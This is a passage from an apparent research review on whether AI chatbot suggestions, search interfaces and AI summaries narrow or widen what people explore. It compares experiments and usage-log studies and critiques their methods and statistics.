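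One participant's message began, "Yeah, give me that information please", and went on to ask for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. This reads like a reply to an offer from the chatbot. If so, some of the one-sided questions were accepted offers, but the researchers did not code them separately. A chatbot that shares a person's opinion could make her questions more one-sided through its answers, its offers or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

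Later work has weakened the idea that chat is unusual in this respect. Leung and Urminsky found that people's Google queries also lean towards what they already believe. They cite the weeks after the 2020 American presidential election, when people in states with a larger Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53).

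*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) directly challenges the worry about learning. In the experiment, 194 participants researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Afterward, the search group listed an average of 2.58 arguments that they had not listed beforehand and the chatbot group 2.77, which was not a significant difference. Their critical reasoning scores were also nearly identical, at 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4. The researchers had expected the chatbot users to do worse on both measures.

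The margin of error runs from about 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot to 0.8 more, so the chatbot is unlikely to have reduced the average by even half an argument. But the chatbot group spent 479 seconds on the task, compared with 329 for the search group. Chatbot users therefore had a lower rate of gain, in foraging theory's terms, at about 0.35 new arguments per minute compared with about 0.47 for search users.

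Yu and colleagues measured the arguments people could list afterwards, not how one-sided their questions were, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about questions. One-sided questions may do little harm if the answers mention the other side anyway. People may also have had little left to learn about these familiar debates. Yu and colleagues cite contrary evidence too. In Melumad and Yun's experiments with 10,462 people, those who learned from a chatbot's summaries gained shallower knowledge and gave advice that others were less likely to adopt.

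### Exploring and carrying out a plan

Whether a narrower search matters depends on the task. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but chose just as well. For a decision with a clear best answer, the extra websites may have been wasted effort.

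Kim and colleagues described a bioinformatics researcher's two weeks with a chatbot. The researcher sent 51 messages before making a plan, and 17 of them explored the subject. Of the 41 sent afterwards, only one did so, while 20 asked for help with faulty code and six with formatting a document. The researcher found the chatbot useful for these narrow jobs but counterproductive for exploring.

Much of the trouble came from checking the chatbot's answers, which averaged 208 words. The researcher knew that any of them could be wrong, so the most frequent follow-up questions were about whether the last answer was true, and at one point the conversation was "moving away from the main task". The participants in the diary experiment mostly didn't check, which left them time to explore but little protection from errors. The researcher's chatbot could not search the web, so someone with a current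 assistant might have less to check.

A larger experiment supports the distinction between exploring and looking for something specific. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. One in twenty participants had the chance to receive a ticket, so they had a reason to search properly. Some used a keyword box and menus for the date and type of event, some used only a chatbot, and some had the menus and the chatbot side by side.

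| Average per person | Menus | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for something not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

People who had only the chatbot searched little more than one of the three categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. Allu and Kagan attribute this to the blank message box. Without a menu, people asked for what they already had in mind or guessed what the catalogue contained. One person asked for "food related events", although the catalogue had none.

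People who began with no particular event in mind did worse with the chatbot alone. The researchers measured how much each person valued their chosen event by finding out how much money they would take instead of a ticket. Among people with no event in mind, the chatbot-only group valued their events about $16 less than the group with menus and $21 less than the group with both. People looking for a specific event did about as well with any of the three.

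Three OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, took turns writing the chatbot's replies, and the choice of model made no reliable difference. Better models might still help people explore, because here the same retrieval system always picked the events and the models only worded the replies. Changing categories also takes only one click with a menu, while a chatbot requires a new message. According to foraging theory, people should visit more patches when it is easier to move between them, so a broader search doesn't necessarily mean that they were more curious.

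Allu and Kagan did not vary whether the chatbot proposed next questions, so their experiment concerns chat interfaces in general. It gives some reason to expect that proposed questions could help, because people searched more widely when they could see options they had not thought of. But the menu showed every category in the catalogue. Three follow-up questions based on the last answer would show much less of the catalogue, and someone who had asked only about concerts might see three more questions about concerts.

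## Proposals designed to widen a search

Suggestions based on the last answer tend to keep a person close to what she has already asked. A system can instead look at what she has been reading and suggest something different. Several research groups have built tools that do this or encourage people to look further in other ways. Their results are the strongest evidence against the view that proposals narrow a search. Some of these tools are AI assistants, but others add suggestions, tips or scores to a search engine and so belong with the older kinds of suggestion.

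### A way out of a repetitive feed

People may be bored with their social media feeds without knowing what they would rather see. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) describes RED-REC, an assistant for this situation. Xie and Qi work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app where people share posts about topics like food, fashion and travel. They interviewed twelve daily users, who all said their feeds became repetitive. Four had tried the search box, and one of them said, "I literally don't know what to type".

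RED-REC works in four stages:

1. After the person has scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appears. If she taps it, the assistant describes her feed, for example by telling her that 75% of it is food and fashion but that she tends to pause at travel posts.
2. The assistant offers three or four options, such as more travel, less food or something completely new. She can also type a reply.
3. If she picks an option, the assistant asks at most one further question, such as whether she prefers weekend trips or long journeys.
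4. New posts replace 20–30% of the old ones each time the feed refreshes.

Xie and Qi tested this with 28 people. Each person spent 15 minutes exploring a plain feed and 15 minutes exploring one with a search box. Half then used RED-REC, and the other half used a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited. The posts came from 14 categories, but about 80% of the posts in each feed initially came from only two or three.

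| Average per person | Feed only | Search | Chat that waits | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories browsed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Increase in entropy (bits) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| Characters typed | 0 | 18 | 73 | 6 |
| Seconds until first look at a rare category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |

An increase of 1.24 bits multiplies the effective number of directions by about 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the chat that waited. RED-REC users therefore spread their attention more evenly as well as reaching more categories. Although the experiment was small, the effect was clear, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.7 categories for the difference between the two chats.

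Part of that difference arose because half of the people given the other chat had not opened it after five minutes. Of these seven people, four said they didn't know what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. An empty message box seems to be a poor starting point for exploring, as it was for the people choosing live events in Allu and Kagan's experiment. RED-REC's advantage over an ordinary search box was nearly as large, and a missed icon can't explain it.

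### Whose breadth it was

The median RED-REC user typed nothing. Conversations averaged 3.2 turns, counting the assistant's opening description, so people typically made about two choices. Yet they browsed 4.6 more categories than people did with the feed alone, so the system must have picked many of the new categories itself. Xie and Qi had no group whose feed changed in the same way without a conversation, so their experiment can't show how much of the widening came from the proposals and how much from the new posts.

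People paid attention to the new posts they received, looking at them for an average of 4.8 seconds, compared with 2.3 for the original ones. Scrolling past a post probably didn't count as browsing, because the starting feeds already contained about seven posts from other categories and people who had only the feed browsed just 2.8 categories. RED-REC users chose what to look at from what the system showed them. Like the person with two ideas in the softmax example, they searched more widely mainly by following directions that were not their own.

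RED-REC users rated their sense of agency 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the chat in which people had to speak first. One of the three statements they rated was about feeling that they were actively exploring. An evaluator can't tell from ratings like these where the directions a person explored came from.

The suggestions probably displaced little in this experiment, because people had few directions of their own. Xie and Qi deliberately made the feeds repetitive and gave people no goal. The suggestions may have helped some people form requests. In the first round, 13 of 14 people only clicked, but of the nine who came back for a third round, four typed something themselves. The gardener, by contrast, arrived with two questions. The people Xie and Qi interviewed also wanted less intervention when they were researching something specific, such as a purchase.

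### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

RED-REC combines a description, a menu, a question and new content. To find out which kind of help makes people's ideas more varied, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several kinds in a creative task. They asked 486 people in Britain to invent a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors or lights. Three groups first wrote down an idea of their own and then worked on it with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

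- With the *rewriting* assistant, people wrote an idea of at most ten words, and the assistant turned it into a fuller and more original one.
- The *suggesting* assistant offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one.
- The *asking* assistant gave a fact or an analogy, asked how it might inspire a different version, and later asked questions about the details.

A fourth group had a plain chatbot, and a fifth had no help.

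The researchers used a language model to convert each idea into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the vectors in a group to find the group's centre, or centroid, and measured how far each idea lay from it:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the idea's vector and the centroid

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If a group's ideas are all alike, the average distance between them is small.

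| | Rewriting | Suggesting | Asking | Plain chatbot | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from first idea to refined idea | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.07 | – | – |
| Distance of final ideas from their own centroid | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Quality, rated by car industry experts | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 41 | 58 | 60 | 50 | 57 |

The changes in the first row are weak evidence for a ranking because they come from an exploratory analysis with two problems. The rewriting group's first ideas were already more spread out than the other groups' before the assistant was involved, at about 0.50 compared with 0.37. The ten-word limit probably caused this, since very short texts can differ a lot in wording. Part of the later drop may therefore have come from the ideas becoming longer. The analysis also measured the refined ideas' distance from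 the centroid of the first ideas. If everyone had moved in the same new direction, their ideas would have ended up close to each other but far from the old centroid, and the analysis would have counted this as more diversity.

The second row avoids both problems by comparing only the final ideas within each group. On this measure, asking still did better than rewriting. But the plain chatbot did as well as asking, and suggesting made little difference compared with no help. Maier and colleagues note that some of the plain chatbot's variety may have come from people who strayed from the task.

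In a repeat of the experiment, 640 people had to invent a product for British students costing less than £40. This time the group using the suggesting assistant had the most diverse ideas. They were 1.04 standard deviations more diverse than the rewriting group's, compared with 0.39 for the asking group. So the small negative figure for suggestions in the first experiment doesn't show that suggestions narrow ideas in general. In both experiments, ideas were least varied when the assistant rewrote them in a single step.

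The conversations show why asking might help. The researchers examined 20 from each group in the first experiment. With the rewriting assistant, 90% of people accepted the new version as it was. With the suggesting assistant, 80% added nothing or only details that the assistant had supplied. With the asking assistant, everyone added something of their own. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the assistant mentioned that such cameras can see in the dark, the person turned the idea into a security system. Adding ideas took more effort than accepting a rewrite, and someone who has just received a full answer may not want to make that effort.

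This measure uses ideas as a proxy for inquiry, and it describes diversity across a group rather than within each person's search. If a hundred people each ask one question and no two questions are alike, the group is very diverse, but each person's effective number of directions is 1. If all hundred people ask the same five questions, each person's number rises to 5, but there are no differences between people. Maier and colleagues collected one final idea from each participant, so their results can't show how many possibilities anyone considered.

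### When to ask and when to guess

An assistant that asks questions takes up people's time, and one that guesses will sometimes be wrong. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give a mathematical model of this trade-off. Imagine that someone asks for a travel plan and has n yes-or-no preferences that she hasn't mentioned. People come in two types with opposite tastes, although each of a person's preferences has a probability p of departing from her type. The system knows how common the types are but not which type she is. It asks about k of her preferences and guesses the rest. Her benefit is

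U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs her as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of people belong to the larger type, and p is 10%. A system that asks nothing will guess the larger type's tastes. It will be wrong about one preference in ten for people of that type and about nine in ten for everyone else. This averages 1.8 wrong guesses per person, so the average benefit is 8.2. Asking one question would reduce the average only to 1.62 wrong guesses, and the benefit would fall to 7.38 after subtracting the burden of answering. A system that maximises the average benefit should therefore ask nothing, even though one person in ten gets a plan that is almost entirely wrong.

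Guessing also limits variety. If the system asks nothing, everyone who makes the same request gets the same plan. In the model, the best system always gives the same plan for the same answers, so k yes-or-no questions can lead to at most 2^k different plans, however much the system knows.

Park and colleagues prove that a designer who cares about people with unusual tastes won't always produce more varied output. As the designer gives more weight to the people the system serves worst, asking more questions can become worthwhile, which makes the output more varied. But with extreme weight on the worst-off, the best number of questions can fall to zero, because someone may still get a plan that is wrong in every respect the system didn't ask about. This reversal didn't appear in their test on real data, which covered 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi. When each question counted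 as 0.3 of a wrong guess, the best number of questions rose from four to all ten as the weight increased.

An assistant's suggested next steps are also guesses about what a person wants. If most people who ask about yellow tomato leaves go on to ask about watering, a system that guesses will suggest watering questions to everyone. Asking the gardener a short question, such as whether any other plants were a worry, might have brought up the virus. But this extends the model beyond what it covers, and it assumes that people can state a preference when asked, which the bored users Xie and Qi interviewed mostly could not do.

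### Reminders to look further

An assistant can also encourage people to search widely without proposing a topic. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with a notepad and a box for short reminders. About every two and a half minutes, a reminder encourages users to open a source, write down their own thoughts, ask a follow-up question or consider a perspective they have overlooked. The researchers wrote the reminders in advance and avoided recommending particular searches, so that users would have to decide for themselves what to ask.

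In the experiment, 146 people spent up to 25 minutes researching either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to let students listen to music during exams. The researchers measured how far each person's queries lay from the centroid of that person's queries, which is closer to breadth of inquiry than a comparison between people. On the music question, the average distance was 0.34 with reminders and 0.28 without (p = 0.045). On the social media question, it was 0.26 with reminders and 0.23 without, which was not a reliable difference. The reminders made no reliable difference to the number of queries, the number of sources people opened or any other measure of search behaviour.

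The one positive result is weak. With eight measures of behaviour, a p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after correction for multiple tests. The measure also tends to rise with the number of queries, because a single query lies at its own centroid and each further query moves the centroid away from the others. People researching music averaged 9.25 queries with reminders and 5.95 without. If every pair of queries has a cosine similarity of 0.4, a set of six scores 0.29 and a set of nine scores 0.32, although the nine are no more different from each other. The difference in the number of queries could therefore account for nearly half of the gap in scores.

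People who received reminders were more confident in their conclusions on both topics. Singh and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt better informed, but the researchers had not yet analysed what people learned. The extra confidence would be a drawback if the reminders made people feel they had searched widely when they had not.

Reminders had a much clearer effect in a search engine. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall Find*, gave 170 people one medical question each, such as whether probiotics help with eczema. Some saw a sidebar, which the researchers call a search companion, beside their search results. It advised people to open and compare pages, and offered queries they could click. Some queries were for looking up unfamiliar terms, and others included additions such as "systematic review". People with the companion viewed an average of 2.64 results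 and made 1.96 searches, compared with 1.30 results and 1.12 searches for people without it.

People with the companion were no more likely to answer correctly, with 73% accuracy in both groups. The companion seemed to help with harder questions and do slight harm on easier ones. But everyone in the ordinary group had answered the three easiest questions correctly, so the companion could not improve accuracy on those. About twelve people saw each question with the companion, so one mistake lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Bink and colleagues suggest that the extra advice may have led people to doubt a correct answer, which is plausible, but the evidence of harm is weak.

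The companion's users consulted more sources about the same medical question. This kind of breadth is often valuable in medicine, but it doesn't show that people thought of other questions. Of the 43 people who opened the advice on rewording queries, 17 clicked a suggested query. Several others didn't click but added similar words to their own searches. As in the Sowiport study, counting clicks alone would have missed this influence.

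### Showing what a person has missed

People might search more widely if they could see how much they had missed. Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, tested this with 876 Americans who searched for five political subjects, including immigration and gun laws. Half of them saw a "completeness" score with their results. Those who saw the score clicked on results about six places lower in the list than the others did. They also clicked on about two more results, but that difference was not statistically significant.

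The score also doesn't measure variety. It is the cosine between the sum of the vectors for the results a person has viewed and the sum for all the results. Suppose 90 results express one view and ten express another, and the two views have vectors at right angles. Someone who reads only the majority view scores 99%, while someone who reads one result from each side scores 78%. A system that used this score to choose suggestions could steer people away from minority views while indicating that they had covered the topic almost completely.

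Umemoto, Yamamoto and Tanaka (2016), in *ScentBar*, used a better measure for this purpose. Their interface shows a bar beside each suggested query, and the bar's length represents how much relevant information the person would gain from its results. The calculation divides a topic into aspects and gives each one a weight for its importance:

gain = sum over aspects of [importance × (1 − product over pages read of (1 − relevance))]

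The bar shows how much this gain would rise if the person read everything the query returned.

The formula favours aspects the searcher has read little about. Suppose watering has an importance of 0.7 to the gardener's problem and disease has 0.3. She has read two pages about watering, each with a relevance of 0.5, so she has covered 75% of that aspect. A third such page would raise her gain by only 0.09, while an equally relevant first page about disease would raise it by 0.15. The bar for disease would therefore be longer, even though watering matters more.

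Umemoto and colleagues tested the interface with 24 people at Kyoto University, who researched dinosaurs, depression, diabetes symptoms and wedding dress codes. Everyone did two tasks with the bars and two without. Both versions took their suggested queries from the same source, so the experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of a single feature of a suggestion.

For the first three topics, people with the bars chose queries that offered more new information, averaging 0.30 versus 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also collected more of it before moving on. Their total gain was about the same as other people's for the first seven minutes and higher after that, which fits the idea that such help matters most once people have used up their own ideas.

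On the dinosaur topic, people with the bars gained less than people without them at most points in the task. The system had wrongly identified the sale of merchandise and model skeletons as important aspects of the topic. Dinosaurs were the only topic with poor estimates, so something else about the topic could be responsible. But Umemoto and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates before they compared the two interfaces, which makes it less likely that they blamed the estimates just to excuse a bad result.

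### Which design features matter

Five features might make a proposal widen a search instead of narrowing it.

| Feature | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leads outside what the person has already seen | Xie and Qi found a large increase in categories | 28 people, and the system also changed the feed |
| Shows how much each direction would add | Umemoto and colleagues varied only the bars | 24 people, and no benefit when the estimates were poor |
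| Leaves the person to work out the answer | Maier and colleagues found more varied ideas than with rewriting | Suggestions did better in their second experiment |
| Reminds the person to look further | Bink and colleagues found more searches and pages viewed | Little sign of more topics |
| Waits until the person has run out of ideas | Interviews and records of when people click | No experiment here varied the timing |

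The idea that where a suggestion leads affects how widely people search has the best support, because the browser experiment found that people explored less when a new tab showed familiar sites than when it showed sites they rarely visited. The support is only moderate for AI assistants, since none of these studies compared ordinary follow-up questions in a chat with questions chosen to lead elsewhere. Nor has a comparable study tested whether the sideways suggestions common in search engines broaden a search.

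Changing when suggestions appear has the weakest direct support but may matter a great deal. Nine of the twelve people Xie and Qi interviewed preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing to one that waited for a request or commented after every refresh. A chatbot that adds suggestions to every answer is most like the assistant that commented after every refresh. It also makes its suggestions before the person has had a chance to use her own ideas, when the suggestions can displace the most of them.

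To suggest something new, an assistant also needs some outline of what there is to explore. RED-REC had 14 fixed categories, and ScentBar had a list of aspects for each topic. An open-ended chat has no such list, so the assistant would have to draw one up for each conversation. If the list left out plant diseases, the suggestions shown to the gardener could look varied and still never include the virus.

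## What chatbot and browsing logs show over months

If assistants' suggestions gradually narrow what people ask about, the narrowing should appear in logs of several months' ordinary use. These logs cover much longer periods than the experiments with assistants did, and they include thousands of people using the product for their own reasons. But none of the studies in this section reports which suggestions people saw, so their evidence is about chatbots and search engines in general.

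### Six months of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To find people who were probably new users, they excluded anyone who had used it between January and March. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, so the sample includes many heavy users even though most people use Copilot on only a few days.

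They split each person's active days into quarters, regardless of the dates. For someone who used Copilot on 40 days, the first quarter is the first ten days of use and the last quarter is the final ten. They leave out people with fewer than four active days and count only the first 50 days of the heaviest users.

The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation with one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact, summarising a text or creating an image. It also chose one of thirty domains, such as programming, travel, or food and drink. Earlier researchers had given GPT-4 similar instructions and compared its labels with people's. Agreement was moderate for intents (kappa 0.57) and better for domains (0.70), on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

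Between the first and last quarters, the number of different intents and domains per person fell by roughly 10% to 30% among light, moderate and heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson call this a shift from exploration to exploitation, meaning that people try fewer uses and rely more on those they know.

Part of the fall may come from users finishing a trial period. Moderate and heavy users created fewer images over time, and heavy users also did less small talk and open-ended chatting, which are common ways to try out a new chatbot. A single attempt at making a picture counts as much as a daily habit, so dropping a few experiments can lower the count considerably.

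The categories are also too coarse to show what may have happened to the gardener. Her questions about watering, fertiliser and viruses would probably all fall into one domain, so the count would be the same whether or not she asked about the virus.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Light and moderate users in this dataset covered more intents and domains over time, while heavy users showed no reliable change.

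The Copilot result is more trustworthy, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled IP address. If a second person in a household starts using the service, the two can look like one user who has taken up new subjects. WildChat users also resemble Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones. Still, WildChat's opposite result is a reason not to assume that people always narrow their use of a chatbot over time.

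### Why the averages misled

Copilot's users as a group changed much more than individuals did. Hicke and Tomlinson took a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day and compared the first ten days of the study with the last ten.

| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
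| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Going to a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Individuals' purposes for using Copilot changed little, so these figures mostly don't reflect people learning to use it for harder tasks. Similarly, the average sentence grew about 50% longer across all users, but only 6% to 10% longer within each person's history.

The difference came from new users. Among people who used Copilot on one to four days, those who started later already behaved like the later population. Suppose existing users generate text in 6% of their conversations and new users in 17%. Once new users account for half of all conversations, the average is 11.5%, even though no one's behavior has changed. Similarly, a company could truthfully report that its users explore more subjects than they did a year ago even if each of them explores fewer.

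Heavy and light users also differed as early as their first conversations, so heavy users' habits don't show what light users would learn with more practice. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that people may not discover better uses on their own and that designers should help them break out of their habits. On this view, suggestions could remedy narrow use, though the study did not test any.

### Settled phrasing, new requests

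People can keep using the same phrasing while asking about new things. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated phrasing from request in the first messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. In "please help me write a Python program", for example, "please help me" is the phrasing and the rest is the request.

The researchers converted requests and phrasings into vectors and counted one as a new type if it was far enough from every type the person had already used. For the 2,032 users with the longest histories, these formulas closely fit the average number of types after n conversations:

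phrasings ≈ 1.004 × ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

requests ≈ 0.645 × n + 0.898

The average person had used about 2.2 types of phrasing after five conversations and 3.5 after twenty. Over the same period, the number of types of request they had made rose from 4.1 to 13.8. People's phrasing had almost settled, but roughly two in three conversations still began with a new type of request.

This result and the Copilot result can both be true because the two studies count different things. Zhu and colleagues might count ten different programming requests as ten types, while Hicke and Tomlinson would count them all under one domain. A person could therefore keep making new types of requests within fewer and fewer domains. Zhu and colleagues found some sign of this. As people gained experience, each request became more similar to the ones just before it, and the trend disappeared when the researchers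 shuffled the order of each person's conversations.

An assistant's suggestions probably don't explain much of the settled phrasing. People write their first message before the assistant replies, so suggestions in that conversation can't have influenced it, though suggestions in earlier conversations might have.

Habit is a more obvious explanation. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this kind of repetition largely to the influence of early conversations. They tried to account for some people being more polite to begin with, but it is hard to separate that from early influence when each person has only one set of first conversations. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

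People seemed to change their phrasing when they switched to a new model. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were very similar to each other, but their first few with GPT-4 were clearly different from those. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration.

That claim goes slightly beyond what the comparison supports. The researchers measured the distance between old and new phrasings, which would also grow if a person switched from one fixed phrase to another. People also chose when to switch to GPT-4, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task. The result does suggest that settled habits can change when the product changes, but it concerns how people ask, not whether they took up new subjects.

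### Other changes in what people ask

Haddad, Bareket and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that scientists' queries became more specific as they gained experience with Asta, a tool that finds papers and writes reports with citations (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026). Broad exploration of a topic accounted for 61.2% of people's first queries, 55.6% of their second to tenth, and 53.5% of later ones.

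The researchers say they followed the same people through all three stages, but fewer than 10% of users made ten or more queries. If the first figure covers everyone's first query, it mostly describes people who soon left, and those who stayed may have asked more specific questions from the start. A specific query also doesn't necessarily mean the person has narrow interests.

By their fourth query, people using Asta's report-writing tool opened the cited evidence 27% more often than at first, while people using its paper-search tool clicked through to papers 24% less often, perhaps because they learned enough from the list of results.

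In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied whether people ask an assistant for a verdict on personal questions or for help thinking them through. They call asking for a verdict "oracle" use. For example, someone might ask whether a text message means that a friend is upset. They could instead ask for several ways to interpret the message, which invites a wider range of possibilities.

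Fifty-two people gave the researchers access to an analysis of their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The same data support different conclusions depending on the comparison:

| Measure, within each person | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Odds that a personal question was an oracle question | Up 40% |
| Number of oracle questions | 2.27 times as many |
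| Number of all messages | 2.02 times as many |
| Oracle questions as a share of all messages | No reliable change |

A 40% rise in the odds would take a person from 50% to about 58% in a year. So people increasingly asked for verdicts when they raised personal matters, but these questions did not make up a larger share of their overall use. Cheng and colleagues found no overall trend in the share of oracle questions in WildChat.

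The researchers compared each person with themselves over time, which ruled out the arrival of new users as the cause. They couldn't rule out changes in the assistants, which companies replaced several times in those years. The sample includes only people who regularly use AI for personal matters, so it excludes anyone who tried this and gave up.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment that tracked how often people questioned a chatbot. The 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Each person did this three times, two weeks apart. The researchers searched the conversations for phrases such as "are you sure" and "that makes sense".

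Signs of questioning rose from 12.8% in the first session to 17.7% in the second, then fell to 15.6% in the third. Only the rise was statistically significant. Yet the paper's discussion section describes a progression from active questioning to passive agreement, citing figures that differ from those in its results section.

Agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But the researchers had removed the news items that the chatbot judged wrongly, so agreeing with it was usually correct. People's accuracy on new items just after the chats was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Since nobody did the same task without AI, fatigue or boredom could also have caused this drop. The experiment offers little evidence that people gradually stop questioning an assistant, and participants couldn't choose their own topics.

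### When Google answers first

An AI summary above Google's search results answers a query rather than suggesting a next step, but it too may lead people to stop looking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced a summary.

| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
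|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

"Ended" means that the person left the browser for at least five seconds, which doesn't show that she had finished with the subject.

The searches with and without summaries also differed in other ways. Google showed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not need to click on anything. Pew Research Center had to repeat the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so it will have misclassified some of the pages people originally saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a later paper with the same figures,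 acknowledges that they can't show whether summaries caused the difference in clicks.

Google rejected Pew's findings. A spokesperson quoted in MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report* said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set". Two weeks after Pew's report, Google's head of Search responded more generally to claims about falling traffic in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote, without giving figures, that the total number of clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year, and that people were searching more and asking longer questions.

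Pew and Google could both be right. If summaries lowered the click rate from 15% to 9% on 18% of searches, the overall rate would fall to about 13.9%. An 8% increase in searches would make up for the lost clicks.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that summaries reduce clicking. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. Summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. People were no more satisfied with their searches when they saw summaries than when they didn't.

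Summaries therefore probably reduce the number of sources people open. These studies didn't measure whether summaries also reduce the number of subjects people look into. Someone who gets an answer without clicking might stop there, or use the time saved to search for something else.

### Assistants and search in the same hour

People whose questions to an assistant become narrower may still explore elsewhere. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) uses data from people in the United States and Britain who agreed to let software record their browsing, including when they messaged an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini and which websites they visited before and after. Iannelli and Ai work for a company, Scrunch AI, and withhold the number of participants as commercially sensitive.

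The researchers counted a session as over after 30 minutes without activity. In sessions with an assistant, they checked for visits to any other web page, including search pages. In sessions with a search engine but no assistant, they checked for visits to pages outside the search engine.

| When people visited other pages | Assistant sessions | Search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.1% | 19.5% |
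| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People were more likely to stay within an assistant than within a search engine, and Iannelli and Ai also found this difference when they compared the same person's use of both. But about two thirds of assistant sessions included other pages. People usually visited content pages after a search, whereas with an assistant they more often visited them beforehand. Those pages may have given them questions to ask, as the documents in the Sowiport study may have supplied search terms.

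More than half of the sessions without other pages consisted of a single message and a single reply. These single-exchange sessions make up 19.0% of all assistant sessions. If the assistant suggested a next step in one of them, the person ignored it for at least the next half hour.

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers define a session and whom they study. When they weighted every session equally, 46.9% of assistant sessions included no other pages under a 15-minute cut-off, compared with 29.2% under a 60-minute one. This share was also much higher in the United States than in Britain. The software missed phone apps, where quick questions may be more common.

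Iannelli and Ai do not claim that assistants caused any of these patterns. People may ask an assistant when a question needs one answer and use a search engine when they want to compare sources. The researchers also don't have the text of the messages, so they can't tell whether two events half an hour apart concern the same subject.

### What else could produce the same curves

None of these studies identifies the effect of a proposal. Some of the data contain traces of proposals, but no study analysed them.

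| Study | What the researchers had or used |
|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Full conversations, with no described record of clickable suggestions |
| Zhu and colleagues | The first message of each conversation |
| Haddad and colleagues | Single queries, after removing ready-made ones and setting aside follow-ups |
| Cheng and colleagues | Labels for users' messages, without the text |
| Rani and colleagues | Full conversations on assigned news items |
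| Pew Research Center | Search terms and visited pages |
| Iannelli and Ai | Times and websites, without the text of messages |

Researchers with full conversations could look for offers at the end of the assistant's replies. Clickable suggestions are harder to recover, because accepted ones may look like typed questions, as Codex's predictions would, and ignored ones may not be recorded. The choice of data can also hide the effect of suggestions. Haddad and colleagues removed the ready-made queries and set aside the follow-ups, where suggestions would have had the most influence.

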